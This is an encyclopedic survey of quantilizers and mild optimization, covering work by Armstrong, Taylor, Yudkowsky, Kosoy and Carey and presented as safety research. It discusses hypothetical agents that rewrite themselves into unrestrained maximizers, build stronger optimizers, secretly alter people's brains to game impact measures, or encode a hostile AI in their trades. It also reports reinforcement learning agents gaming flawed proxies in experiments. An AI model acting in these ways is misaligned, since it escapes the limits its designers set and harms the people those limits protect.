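# Critiques of quantilizers and later work on mild optimization

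## From satisficers to quantilizers and mild optimization, 2011 to 2016

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks at random from the better part of a trusted range of actions. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 as a safer alternative to the agents of textbook decision theory, which always take the best action they can find. The proposal belongs to a wider search for mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without looking for extreme solutions. Nearly all of this work is theoretical. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the discussion, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

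Critics have asked how useful the quantilizer's safety guarantee is in practice, and whether such an agent would stay mild or would build, or turn itself into, an agent that optimizes without restraint. The second worry is older than the quantilizer and was first raised about a simpler agent, the satisficer.

### Maximizers, proxies and satisficers

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

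Designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a proxy utility function, which may differ from the true one. Taylor's example is an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that an action does and that the proxy leaves out. The general problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it hard. For example, among ordinary paperclip factories, output is a fair guide to how useful a factory is to its owner, but a factory that makes an extreme number of paperclips is probably bad for the owner because it had to sacrifice something else.

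One natural remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. This sense of the term goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s. If the agent's utility is the number of paperclips and its threshold is 9, it will accept an action that gives a 90 percent chance of ten paperclips, and it has no reason to turn the rest of the universe into more.

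### Armstrong's argument of 2011

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) granted that satisficing looks attractive in theory but argued that it fails for any agent able to rewrite itself. For any utility U, expected U is at least as high with a U-maximizer in the world as with a U-satisficer, because the maximizer always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes does not. (Armstrong set aside the special case in which other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.) A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for meeting its threshold could therefore also meet it by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to its new self, which may well be easier for a self-improving agent. Armstrong concluded that unless designers manage to ban every variant of this move, they should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous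 as maximizers.

The comparison shows only that becoming a maximizer is one of the acceptable actions. Whether the agent takes it depends on how it chooses among them, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. Commenters on the post quickly noticed this. One pointed out that a satisficer takes the first good-enough option it finds, so the outcome depends on the order of the search. On that view, Armstrong's conclusion follows only if easy options come first and self-rewriting is among them.

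Another commenter asked why an agent whose expected utility was already above the threshold would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not, since an agent that could always meet its threshold just by staying as it was would never get anything done. This only partly answers the question, because an agent above the threshold has no reason to change, though it has no reason not to either. Below the threshold, as a further comment noted, the agent could make the decisions a maximizer would make without changing its own code.

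A commenter called BruceyB then found a case in which leaving the code alone does not work. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows before the toss that, as a satisficer, she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Her prospects are therefore

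½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which falls short. A maximizer in her place would decline the 9 and take the 10, which gives

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

So she meets the threshold only if she rewrites herself as a maximizer. The case is contrived, as its inventor said, but it fills the gap in the original argument by making the change the only acceptable action.

The argument assumes that Sally judges each move when she comes to it. An agent with an updateless decision theory would choose a whole strategy before the toss ("decline the 9 if it comes") and keep to it, so it would not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong accepted the point but replied that an updateless satisficer already behaves as a maximizer in many such situations, and that one with limited computing power might still rewrite itself as a precaution, in case it could not work out every strategy in advance. A commenter answered that the updateless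 satisficer is still the milder agent, because its old way of breaking ties applies wherever several strategies clear the threshold.

A longer exchange in the comments concerned the definition of a satisficer. One critic argued that Armstrong had given the agent a maximizer's utility function and then added a threshold for contentment from outside, so the agent was bound to treat the threshold as an obstacle. If the limit were part of the function, with utility rising up to 9 paperclips and then staying flat, the critic said, the agent would no longer want to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that their disagreement was mostly about terminology. The bounded version is no safer because, as another commenter argued, an agent that wants exactly nine paperclips would take over the universe to build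 better and better ways of checking that there are nine.

Satisficing can also fail without self-modification. Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing for advanced AI in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* and acknowledged this flaw. Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate it with a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent probability of success. The first plan the system considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. Since that plan meets the requirement, the system would not need to look for another.

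### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor's design replaces the threshold with a share of a probability distribution. It needs a base distribution that the designers trust, which gives each available action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected proxy utility and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer thus draws from the top tenth of the base distribution's probability, ranked by expected proxy utility. At q = 1 the agent samples from the whole base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer.

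Write p(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Each action in the top fraction has P(a) = p(a)/q, each action below it has P(a) = 0, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. In every case P(a) is at most p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which may be zero but never negative. Then

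Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This result is attractive because its derivation does not depend on what the cost is or which actions carry it, so the bound applies even to harms the designers have not thought of.

For example, there might be 1,000 equally likely actions. The one that the proxy ranks highest does 1,000 units of hidden harm, and the other 999 do none.

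| Agent | Actions it draws from | Chance of the harmful action | Expected hidden cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base distribution | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Maximizer | 1 | certain | 1,000 |

This is the worst case for a quantilizer because all the harm comes from the action that ranks highest on the proxy, and the expected harm reaches the limit exactly. If the harmful action ranked last instead, neither quantilizer would cause any harm.

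Taylor also proved that no other agent gets more expected utility under the same restriction. If an agent must keep its expected cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible cost function, it cannot give any action a probability above p(a)/q. Otherwise, it would exceed the limit for a cost function that is zero everywhere except on that action. The agent therefore gets the most expected utility by giving the best action its maximum allowed probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

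The idea first appeared in a forum post of 28 September 2015. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence lists the paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, under its 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. In its announcement, *New paper*, MIRI presented quantilization as a formal version of satisficing and responded directly to Armstrong's objection. MIRI wrote that maximizing can be a very good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution treats handing the job to a maximizer as bizarre, the quantilizer will avoid it, however much proxy utility the maximizer would deliver. This protection depends on the base distribution, because the quantilizer's probability of taking any action a, including building a maximizer, is capped at p(a)/q, and that cap is low only where p(a) is small.

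MIRI acknowledged other weaknesses. Quantilizers behave badly in repeated games, which Vanessa Kosoy addressed in 2018 with a version for decisions over many steps. They also behave badly when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to be very good or very bad. Taylor had raised this possibility in the 2015 post, because small everyday acts may have enormous consequences through butterfly effects. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of harm and the other half do 101 units of good. On average, the base distribution does slightly more good than harm, and people find it acceptable. But its expected hidden cost, which counts only the harm, is 50, so the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer is 500. That limit rules out nothing, because it is five times the harm of the worst action available.

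Taylor et al. considered the choice of base distribution the main problem. A random draw from it has to be safe, but a random draw from its top 1 percent also has to be likely to solve the task. For a hard task, it is not obvious that such a distribution exists, let alone that anyone could write it down.

### The proxy as an estimate

In a second post, of 9 January 2016, Taylor reinterpreted the same mathematics in terms of Goodhart's law. The proxy is now an estimate of the true utility, and the designers assume that the average gap between the two under the base distribution is at most k. The gap for a single action can still be much larger. An action with a base probability of one in a thousand could have a proxy score that is too high by up to 1,000 times k without violating the assumption, and a maximizer seeks out actions with inflated scores.

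Now suppose an adversary chooses the true utility, within the limit k, to make the agent's choice turn out as badly as possible. Taylor showed that the agent's best reply is to use a quantilizer for some value of q, or to do nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a result above zero. The gap between proxy and true utility is the hidden cost here, so by the earlier bound the agent's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q.

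Selecting harder can lower the guarantee even when it raises the expected proxy utility, because the subtracted term k/q grows as q shrinks. Suppose, hypothetically, that k is 1 and the expected proxy utility is 30 at q = 0.1 and 60 at q = 0.01. The guarantee is 30 − 10 = 20 in the first case and 60 − 100 = −40 in the second. The 2016 reading assumes that k is known, which may not be true of real proxies.

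### Arbital's account of mild optimization

Yudkowsky, another MIRI researcher, put the quantilizer in a wider context in Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a now defunct website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. The archived index, Arbital's *By Tag*, names him as the author. The article's exact date is uncertain, but 2016 is a reasonable guess. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the Arbital articles to around 2015 to 2017, and this one can hardly be earlier than 2015 because it discusses Taylor's quantilizer. Yudkowsky (2016), *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, dated 15 March of that year, has a shorter treatment with the same example and much the same wording.

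For example, someone might ask a powerful AI, built to carry out limited tasks, to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer would paint the car and stop, without going on to fill the galaxies with pink cars or trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

Yudkowsky distinguished mild optimization from low impact, a neighbouring proposal in which the AI tries to change as little of the world as possible beyond its task. A low-impact agent may still try as hard as it can to minimize its impact, and it would then find any flaw in how its designers measured impact. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that subtly changes people's brains so that nobody notices their cars are pink. Taylor et al. describe an AI that builds a house for someone and then keeps that person out, because a new occupant would count as an effect on the world. A mild optimizer would get its impact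 fairly low and then stop, so it would be less likely to exploit flaws in the measure. Yudkowsky wanted both properties, since an agent that is only mild could still stumble on an easy plan with vast side effects.

Capping the utility does not produce mildness either. If utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, so the agent prefers a plan with a probability of 0.9999 to one with 0.999. The agent can never be completely certain, so one more coat of paint, camera or spare car would always raise the probability a little. If using slightly more energy can always improve the plan slightly, the agent will end up using all the energy it can reach. The agent in Armstrong's comment thread never stops counting its nine paperclips for the same reason.

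A threshold on expected utility, say 0.95, at least lets the agent stop. But a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success also meets the threshold, and so, probably, does a plan to replace oneself with a maximizer. Arbital repeats this last point from Armstrong and extends it to agents that cannot rewrite themselves. Their reasoning can reintroduce hard optimization at the many steps where taking the top-ranked option is no harder than taking a random good one. So can the many ordinary plans that involve building something that optimizes, even if it is only a thermostat.

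Yudkowsky argued that satisficing is reflectively consistent, because a satisficer that examines its own way of deciding finds it acceptable and would build another satisficer. But it is not reflectively stable, because the satisficer also finds other ways of deciding acceptable, including a maximizer's. On this view, stability is the central difficulty of mild optimization. Building a second AI that optimizes hard must not count as a mild solution, even if it takes the first AI very little effort, though building an equally mild AI might. Yudkowsky thought the problem was hard to reproduce in toy models or the machine learning systems of the time, and expected progress to come from mathematical analysis. Taylor et al. were more willing to experiment on mildness more generally. They suggested test environments like old Atari games with exploitable bugs, to find methods that score well without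 exploiting them.

Arbital presents the quantilizer as possible progress toward stability but describes it differently from Taylor. Taylor's agent ranks actions drawn from a distribution such as human behaviour. Yudkowsky's agent considers the outcomes that would be likely if it took a null action (roughly, did nothing) and aims for a random outcome in, say, the top 1 percent of those. The justification again assumes an adversary who can make any outcome terrible, provided that doing nothing stays tolerable on average. The adversary can make an outcome very bad with little effect on that average if the outcome is very improbable under the null action, so the agent avoids steering toward any single narrow future.

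Yudkowsky concluded from this that a quantilizer is not "just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximizer, or to follow a policy that involves building a more powerful optimizer. A satisficer, by contrast, accepts becoming a maximizer as readily as anything else that clears its threshold. The claim about quantilizers matters most for the later debate. The article gives no proof of it, and later writers tested it.

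Yudkowsky also worried that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable under the status quo, a quantilizer would seem to choose policies that fall short of them. The pink car example shows how severe this could be for an agent that quantilizes over outcomes. Suppose the car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up pink if the AI is idle. With q = 0.01, the agent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 100, so it can raise that chance only to 1 percent. Taylor's version avoids the problem here because people who are asked to paint a car pink mostly do it, but it would fail in the same way on a task at which people almost never succeed.

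## Kosoy's quantilizers for decisions over many steps, 2018

The 1/q bound on expected hidden cost covers a single decision, but most useful agents would act many times. Suppose an agent quantilizes separately at each of three steps, with q = 0.1. At each step it can make an action up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so it can make a particular sequence of three actions up to 1,000 times as likely. If all the harm comes from that one sequence, the expected hidden cost can be 1,000 times that of the base distribution. Over ten steps the factor is ten billion, which makes the bound useless in practice.

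The agent could instead quantilize once, over whole sequences of actions, which keeps the factor at ten. Taylor compared the two approaches in a 2015 post, using a pair of games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. With q = 0.125, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers of at least 0.875, and its expected hidden cost can be 64 times that of the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes over both games together draws uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and its expected hidden cost can be at most 8 times that of the base distribution. Its average total utility is lower, about 1.67 instead of 1.88.

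Taylor found one special case in which quantilizing each game separately is acceptable. If the games are independent and the total hidden cost is the sum of the hidden costs of each game, then each game's expected cost is at most 1/q times its usual level. The expected total is therefore also at most 1/q times its usual level, however many games there are.

The assumption that costs are additive can fail badly, as Taylor showed with a trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each choice a probability of ½. Unknown to the designers, another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. An AI whose trades encoded a hostile AI would never make any single choice more than twice as likely as usual, so someone who assumed additive costs would judge it at most twice as costly as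 the base distribution. Taylor noted that quantilizing each choice separately would not lead to this outcome, but the additive assumption does not rule it out. Taylor left open whether some intermediate assumption would allow separate quantilizing and still rule out the trading scheme.

### A game against an adversary

Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, generalized the additive case in a forum post of 12 April 2018. Her setting is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a model with finitely many states and actions in which each action leads from one state to the next with known probabilities. Each state s has a reward R(s), and a policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. Time discounting gives each time step a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Under geometric discounting, each step's weight is λ times the previous step's, for some λ between 0 and 1.

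A reference policy σ replaces the base distribution. It is the trusted way of acting, such as what a human would do in each state. For any policy π, let Z_π(s) be the share of discounted time the agent spends in state s. These shares add up to 1, and the policy's expected reward is Σ Z_π(s)·R(s).

Kosoy then set up a game. The agent picks a policy π, and an adversary picks a penalty P(s) for every state. The penalties cannot be negative, and their average under the reference policy must be at most 1:

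Σ Z_σ(s)·P(s) ≤ 1.

The agent's payoff is its expected reward minus its expected penalty weighted by a number η. A policy is quantilal if its worst-case payoff against the adversary is as high as possible. In effect, the agent plans for the worst of a set of utility functions, an idea that later work on infrafunctions developed further.

Kosoy suggested setting η to the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true utility under the reference policy, much like k in Taylor's 2016 post. The agent's expected true utility is then at least the value of the game. Designers could also cap the worst-case penalty and maximize reward under that cap. This is nearly equivalent, because each η corresponds to some cap.

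Kosoy's Proposition 1 removes the adversary from the problem. A policy is quantilal exactly when it maximizes

Σ Z_π(s)·R(s) − η · max Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where the maximum runs over all states that the agent visits. In words, the agent maximizes its expected reward minus η times the largest ratio between how often it visits a state and how often the reference policy does. (The logarithm of that largest ratio is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.)

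The proof starts from the same argument as the 1/q bound. If the largest ratio is r, the agent's expected penalty is at most r times the reference policy's, and therefore at most r. The adversary can reach that limit by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio. If the agent enters a state that the reference policy never visits, the adversary can make the penalty there arbitrarily large without raising the reference policy's expected penalty, so the agent has no guarantee. A quantilal agent therefore visits only states that the reference policy sometimes reaches.

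The ratio is also larger when harm compounds across steps. Suppose the reference policy takes a rare option with probability 1/10 at each of three steps. If a state can be reached only by taking the rare option all three times, an agent that always takes it will visit that state 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, and the formula subtracts 1,000η. But if each rare option leads to a separate state and doesn't affect later steps, the largest ratio is 10, as in Taylor's independent games.

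### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Kosoy. From a start state with reward 0, the agent moves to A, B or C and stays there. The rewards are 10 in A, 8 in B and 0 in C. Geometric discounting with λ = ½ puts half the total weight on the start state. The reference policy chooses A with probability 0.01, B with probability 0.19 and C with probability 0.80, and η is 0.1.

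| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Expected reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate the reference policy | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Always choose B | 0, 1, 0 | 4.00 | 5.26 | 3.47 |
| Quantilal policy | 0.05, 0.95, 0 | 4.05 | 5 | 3.55 |
| Maximize reward | 1, 0, 0 | 5.00 | 100 | −5.00 |

The maximizer does badly because the reference policy spends only 0.005 of its discounted time in A, so the adversary can set the penalty there at 200 and still keep the average at 1. An agent that spends half its discounted time in A has an expected penalty of 100. Multiplying by η reduces this to 10, so the agent's guaranteed value is 5 − 10 = −5. The quantilal policy visits A and B five times as often as the reference policy does, so its value is 4.05 − 0.5 = 3.55.

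Allowing a ratio above 5 does not help. Up to 5, the agent can shift probability from C to the two good states, and each extra unit of ratio adds 0.81 to the expected reward. Above 5, C has no probability left to shift, so the agent can only move probability from B to A, which adds 0.01 per unit and incurs a penalty of 0.1. The same policy is best for any η between 0.01 and 0.81. The agent should maximize if η is smaller than that and imitate if it is larger.

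In this example the quantilal policy is the same as an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.2, because A and B make up the top fifth of the reference policy's choices. The match depends on there being only one real decision. If the agent could freely divide its time among the states, it would sample from the top fraction of the reference policy's visits, ranked by reward. Here it would spend all its time in A and B, which make up the top tenth of those visits, for a guaranteed value of 7.1. But no policy can do this, because half the weight falls on the start whatever the agent does.

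In a larger MDP the restrictions interact more, because the agent may have to pass through several states to spend more time in another, and each state has its own ratio to the reference policy. Kosoy found no general description of a quantilal policy as a draw from a top fraction.

### What kind of policy, and how to compute it

An agent in an ordinary MDP can act optimally without remembering its history, and Kosoy proved a similar result for quantilal policies. At least one is always Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and time step. The proof starts with any quantilal policy and averages its choices at each state and time over all the histories that lead there. The new policy visits every state as often as the old one, so it has the same guaranteed value. Under geometric discounting, the agent can use a stationary policy, which depends on the state alone.

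Quantilal policies differ from optimal policies in ordinary MDPs in two ways. First, an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, but a quantilal policy may have to. In the example, the best fixed choice, B, guarantees 3.47, while the quantilal policy guarantees 3.55. Second, the quantilal policy can depend on where the agent starts, because the starting point affects how often the reference policy visits each state, and therefore how large a penalty the adversary can place there.

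Kosoy's first post also gave an algorithm that finds the guaranteed value exactly, and the policy to any desired precision, in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). A follow-up of the same date, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018), improved this to an exact policy. The method assumes geometric discounting and rational inputs. It solves a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints.

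The unknowns are the guaranteed value V and, for every state s and action a, the share φ(s,a) of discounted time that the agent spends in s taking a. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, and they must be zero in states that the reference policy never visits. They must also agree with the dynamics of the MDP, so that for each state t

Σ φ(t,a) = (1 − λ)·(probability of starting in t) + λ · Σ φ(s,a)·(probability that a leads from s to t).

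The sum on the left runs over the actions available in t, and the one on the right over all states and actions. Finally, for every state s that the reference policy visits,

V ≤ expected reward − η · Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

Each of these last constraints corresponds to one pure strategy of the adversary, putting the entire penalty on that state. Any other penalty is a mixture of these (smaller penalties only help the agent), so one constraint per state is enough. In the example, the constraints for A and B both limit V to 3.55, while those for the start and C allow 3.95 and 4.05. Solving the program gives the shares, and the agent then takes action a in state s with probability φ(s,a) divided by the total for that state.

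A commenter on Taylor's 2015 post doubted that any tractable algorithm could do well against every possible cost function. Kosoy's result answers a narrow version of this objection. For a known finite MDP with a penalty on each state, quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the running time depends on the number of states, which is enormous in most realistic problems.

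### Assumptions

The guarantee requires a finite MDP whose transition probabilities the agent already knows. The hidden penalty must also be a sum over individual states, with no extra harm from particular combinations of them. In Taylor's trading AI example, much depends on how the states are defined. If the state records only the latest trade, the model cannot represent the danger. If it includes the whole file of past trades, a file containing the hostile program is a state that the reference policy almost never reaches, and the ratio penalizes any attempt to reach it. But a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, far too many states for any computer to list.

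The linear program also requires the frequency with which the reference policy visits each state. If the reference policy is stationary and fully specified, a computer can calculate this from the transition probabilities. Nobody has a full specification of human behaviour, so a real system would have to learn a model of it. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied a related safeguard that keeps an agent close to a trusted policy by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas Kosoy takes the ratio's largest value. They showed that the limit no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when a Bayesian predictive model replaces the trusted policy. Their result does not automatically apply to Kosoy's stricter measure, but it is a reason to doubt that a learned reference policy would be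 an adequate substitute.

### The planned extensions

Kosoy planned to extend the work to reinforcement learning, in which the agent does not know the MDP and has to learn it by acting. A learning agent can fall into a trap, a state from which it cannot recover. Kosoy expected quantilization to give some protection against traps if the designers know that the reference policy has only a small chance of falling into one. Kosoy also planned to cover continuous states and environments that the agent can only partly observe.

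Kosoy also planned to combine quantilization with delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand some of its decisions to an external advisor. The version in Kosoy's October 2017 post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, needed a "sane" advisor, roughly one who keeps out of traps and has some chance of taking the best action. In the combined version, the advisor's behaviour would serve as the reference policy, which the agent would learn along the way. The advisor would no longer have to be sane, but the guarantee would be weaker. It would be relative to a quantilal policy instead of an optimal one, with an extra loss proportional to how often the advisor falls into traps.

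Kosoy published more on delegation. A paper that MIRI announced in April 2019 bounds the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall against the best policy, without assuming that the environment is free of traps or that the agent can start over in repeated episodes. The planned merger with quantilization seems not to have happened. LessWrong's list of posts on quantilization, which runs to June 2025, includes none by Kosoy after the two from April 2018.

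Kosoy returned to the idea in discussion. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that delegation might not stop an AI from building a self-replicating machine if the advisor failed to recognize it as one. Kosoy replied that the advisor would avoid complicated plans they did not understand, so the AI would have to avoid them too. Kosoy added that a better version of the theory would limit how far the AI's policy could depart from the advisor's, using a measure like the one in the 2018 post. In a later proposal, Kosoy used quantilization of the user's own policy, with its 1/q bound, but only in a proof that a suitably safe policy exists. Asked whether it was limiting to draw only on what the user might do, Kosoy agreed that it was but said safety required it.

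*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which predates Kosoy's posts, applies quantilization to a reinforcement learning agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 5 percent of those states are corrupt and worth nothing, the average true reward across all of them is still at least δ − 0.05. This method needs no human reference policy, but it works only if high-reward states are common and few of them are corrupt. The argument is also weaker if the agent cannot stay in a good state and must spend much of its time travelling between good states.

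Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* (2025) is a project proposal for the research programme AI Safety Camp. It is meant for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks and does not need a list of every state. The agent would imitate complete runs of the reference policy in which the total reward reaches a threshold. In a deterministic environment, this is ordinary quantilization over sequences of actions.

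When outcomes depend on chance, the method can favour a lucky action over one with a higher expected reward. Suppose one action always earns 5 and another earns 10 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. With a threshold of 10, only runs with winning gambles qualify, so the agent always gambles and earns 1 on average. Kosoy's formula avoids this mistake because it uses the expected reward of a policy, but Kolb considers it infeasible to quantilize over whole policies in a way that breaks down into separate choices of action. The proposal is to adjust the learning algorithm instead, and to test it on environments with deliberately flawed rewards and on small language models.

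## Limits of the guarantee, an experiment and Rob Miles's video, 2019 to 2021

Taylor's 1/q bound and Kosoy's version for MDPs both treat whatever the proxy leaves out as a harm, but real proxies leave out benefits too. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford University, worked out how omitted benefits affect the guarantee.

### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

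Carey split the true utility of an action into the proxy U and a hidden part I, which is negative where the action does harm that U omits and positive where it does good that U omits. The designers don't know I and assume only that its average under the base distribution, here a set of human demonstrations, is at least −k. The rationale is that teachers may forget to write something down, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. As in Taylor's 2016 post, the agent seeks the best result it can guarantee against an adversary, who here picks the worst I that fits the assumption.

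If the hidden part can only be harmful, this is Taylor's setting, and a quantilizer with a suitable q has the best guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, a workshop paper, extended the result to hidden benefits of at most c per action. The quantilizer's guarantee is then

expected proxy utility − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q.

The last term is needed because hidden benefits elsewhere in the base distribution can offset hidden harms in the average. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the agent subtracts 10 if there are no hidden benefits, but 55 if hidden benefits can be as large as 5.

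But if harms have a limit c and benefits have none, a maximizer has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. A quantilizer never takes the actions below its cutoff, so the adversary can assign enormous benefits to those actions, which keeps the average under the base distribution above −k, and assign the full loss c to everything the quantilizer might do. The quantilizer is then guaranteed only its expected proxy utility minus c. A maximizer faces the same loss but has more proxy utility. Imitating the demonstrations guarantees their average proxy utility minus k, which is better still if c is large. Any other strategy guarantees at most a weighted average of the maximizer's figure and the imitator's, so it cannot beat the higher of the two.

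If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. The adversary can assign a huge harm to the first action and a huge benefit to the second, balanced so that the average under the base distribution is unchanged. The agent's own average can then fall without limit.

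The figures below are illustrative. The average proxy utility is 4 under the base distribution and 9 in its top tenth. The best action scores 10 and has a base probability of 0.001, and k is 0.2.

| What the proxy may leave out | Imitate | Quantilize, q = 0.1 | Maximize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm without limit, no benefit | 3.8 | 7 | −190 |
| Harm up to 3, benefit without limit | 3.8 | 6 | 7 |
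| Harm up to 8, benefit without limit | 3.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Harm and benefit without limit | 3.8 | none | none |

Carey also considered agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy and a bonus for acting like a human, as many published algorithms do. Such an agent still tends to settle on one action. If there is a continuum of actions, that action has probability zero under the base distribution, and the possible loss is again unlimited. The quantilizer avoids this by spreading its choice over many actions, which a bonus for human-like behaviour does not ensure.

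Carey thought it unrealistic to put a limit on the harm that an AI could do. For a fully general, autonomous task, the case with no limits in either direction seemed the most apt, because of the butterfly effects that Taylor had raised. Imitation would then be the only safe course, and Carey's worry about it was that an imitator might think faster than people but not better. For some narrower tasks, the assumption that only harms are hidden might be reasonable. Quantilizing would be worthwhile on four conditions:

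1. It is enough to improve on the human demonstrator by some small factor 1/q.
2. Everything important is either in the utility function or in the demonstrations.
3. The AI does not make astronomically good, unseen effects rarer than they were.
4. The proxy rises steeply enough among the better actions to make it worth departing from imitation.

The fourth condition holds when some actions are fairly common in the base distribution and score well above its average. The third condition is the hardest to check because it concerns effects that nobody has listed.

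A comment thread under the post raised one more assumption, that the base distribution does not adapt to the selection method. A commenter compared quantilizing to paying teachers a bonus for reaching a set test score, which would give good teachers little reason to teach to the test. Carey replied that it is more like hiring a teacher at random from those above a threshold. This works best if the amount of counterfeit performance among the candidates is fixed. If they learn how the selection works and exploit the test as far as they can, the amount of counterfeit performance has no bound. Demonstrations recorded before anyone chose the proxy avoid this problem, but a base distribution made up of agents who respond to incentives may not.

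### Quantilizing human demonstrations

Carey ended the post by saying that the matter now needed experiments, and the workshop paper reported some. Carey presented the paper at SafeML, a workshop on safe machine learning at the 2019 ICLR conference. The experiments used three standard test environments, each with a flawed proxy in place of the usual reward. In each environment, Carey trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy, and the agent exploited the proxy's flaws.

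| Environment | Proxy | True measure | What the maximizer did | Human runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated walking robot | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
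| Video Pinball, an Atari game | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | 380 |

Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the top fraction q of the human runs, ranked by proxy score. An imitator trained on all the runs served as a second baseline. The paper's methods section gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but the results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each value. The paper reports these results in a chart, without a table of scores.

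The quantilizers had a higher true score than the maximizer in all three environments, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

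The pattern also reverses the theory's prediction. Video Pinball is the one environment where the hidden part can only be harmful, so the guarantee applies there, yet quantilizing helped only in Hopper. Carey pointed to two sources of error that the theorems leave out: the agent has only a sample of human behaviour, and the network only approximates the distribution it should draw from. These errors could be serious because the samples are small. At q = 0.01, about 38 runs remain in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, where the network has to learn from screen images. Hopper had another advantage, because forward lean correlated with better performance among the human players.

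Carey concluded that quantilization has useful guarantees only if hidden benefits are bounded, but that it may help more widely in practice. The experiment is early and small, and it mostly shows that imitating good human runs is safer than maximizing a bad proxy.

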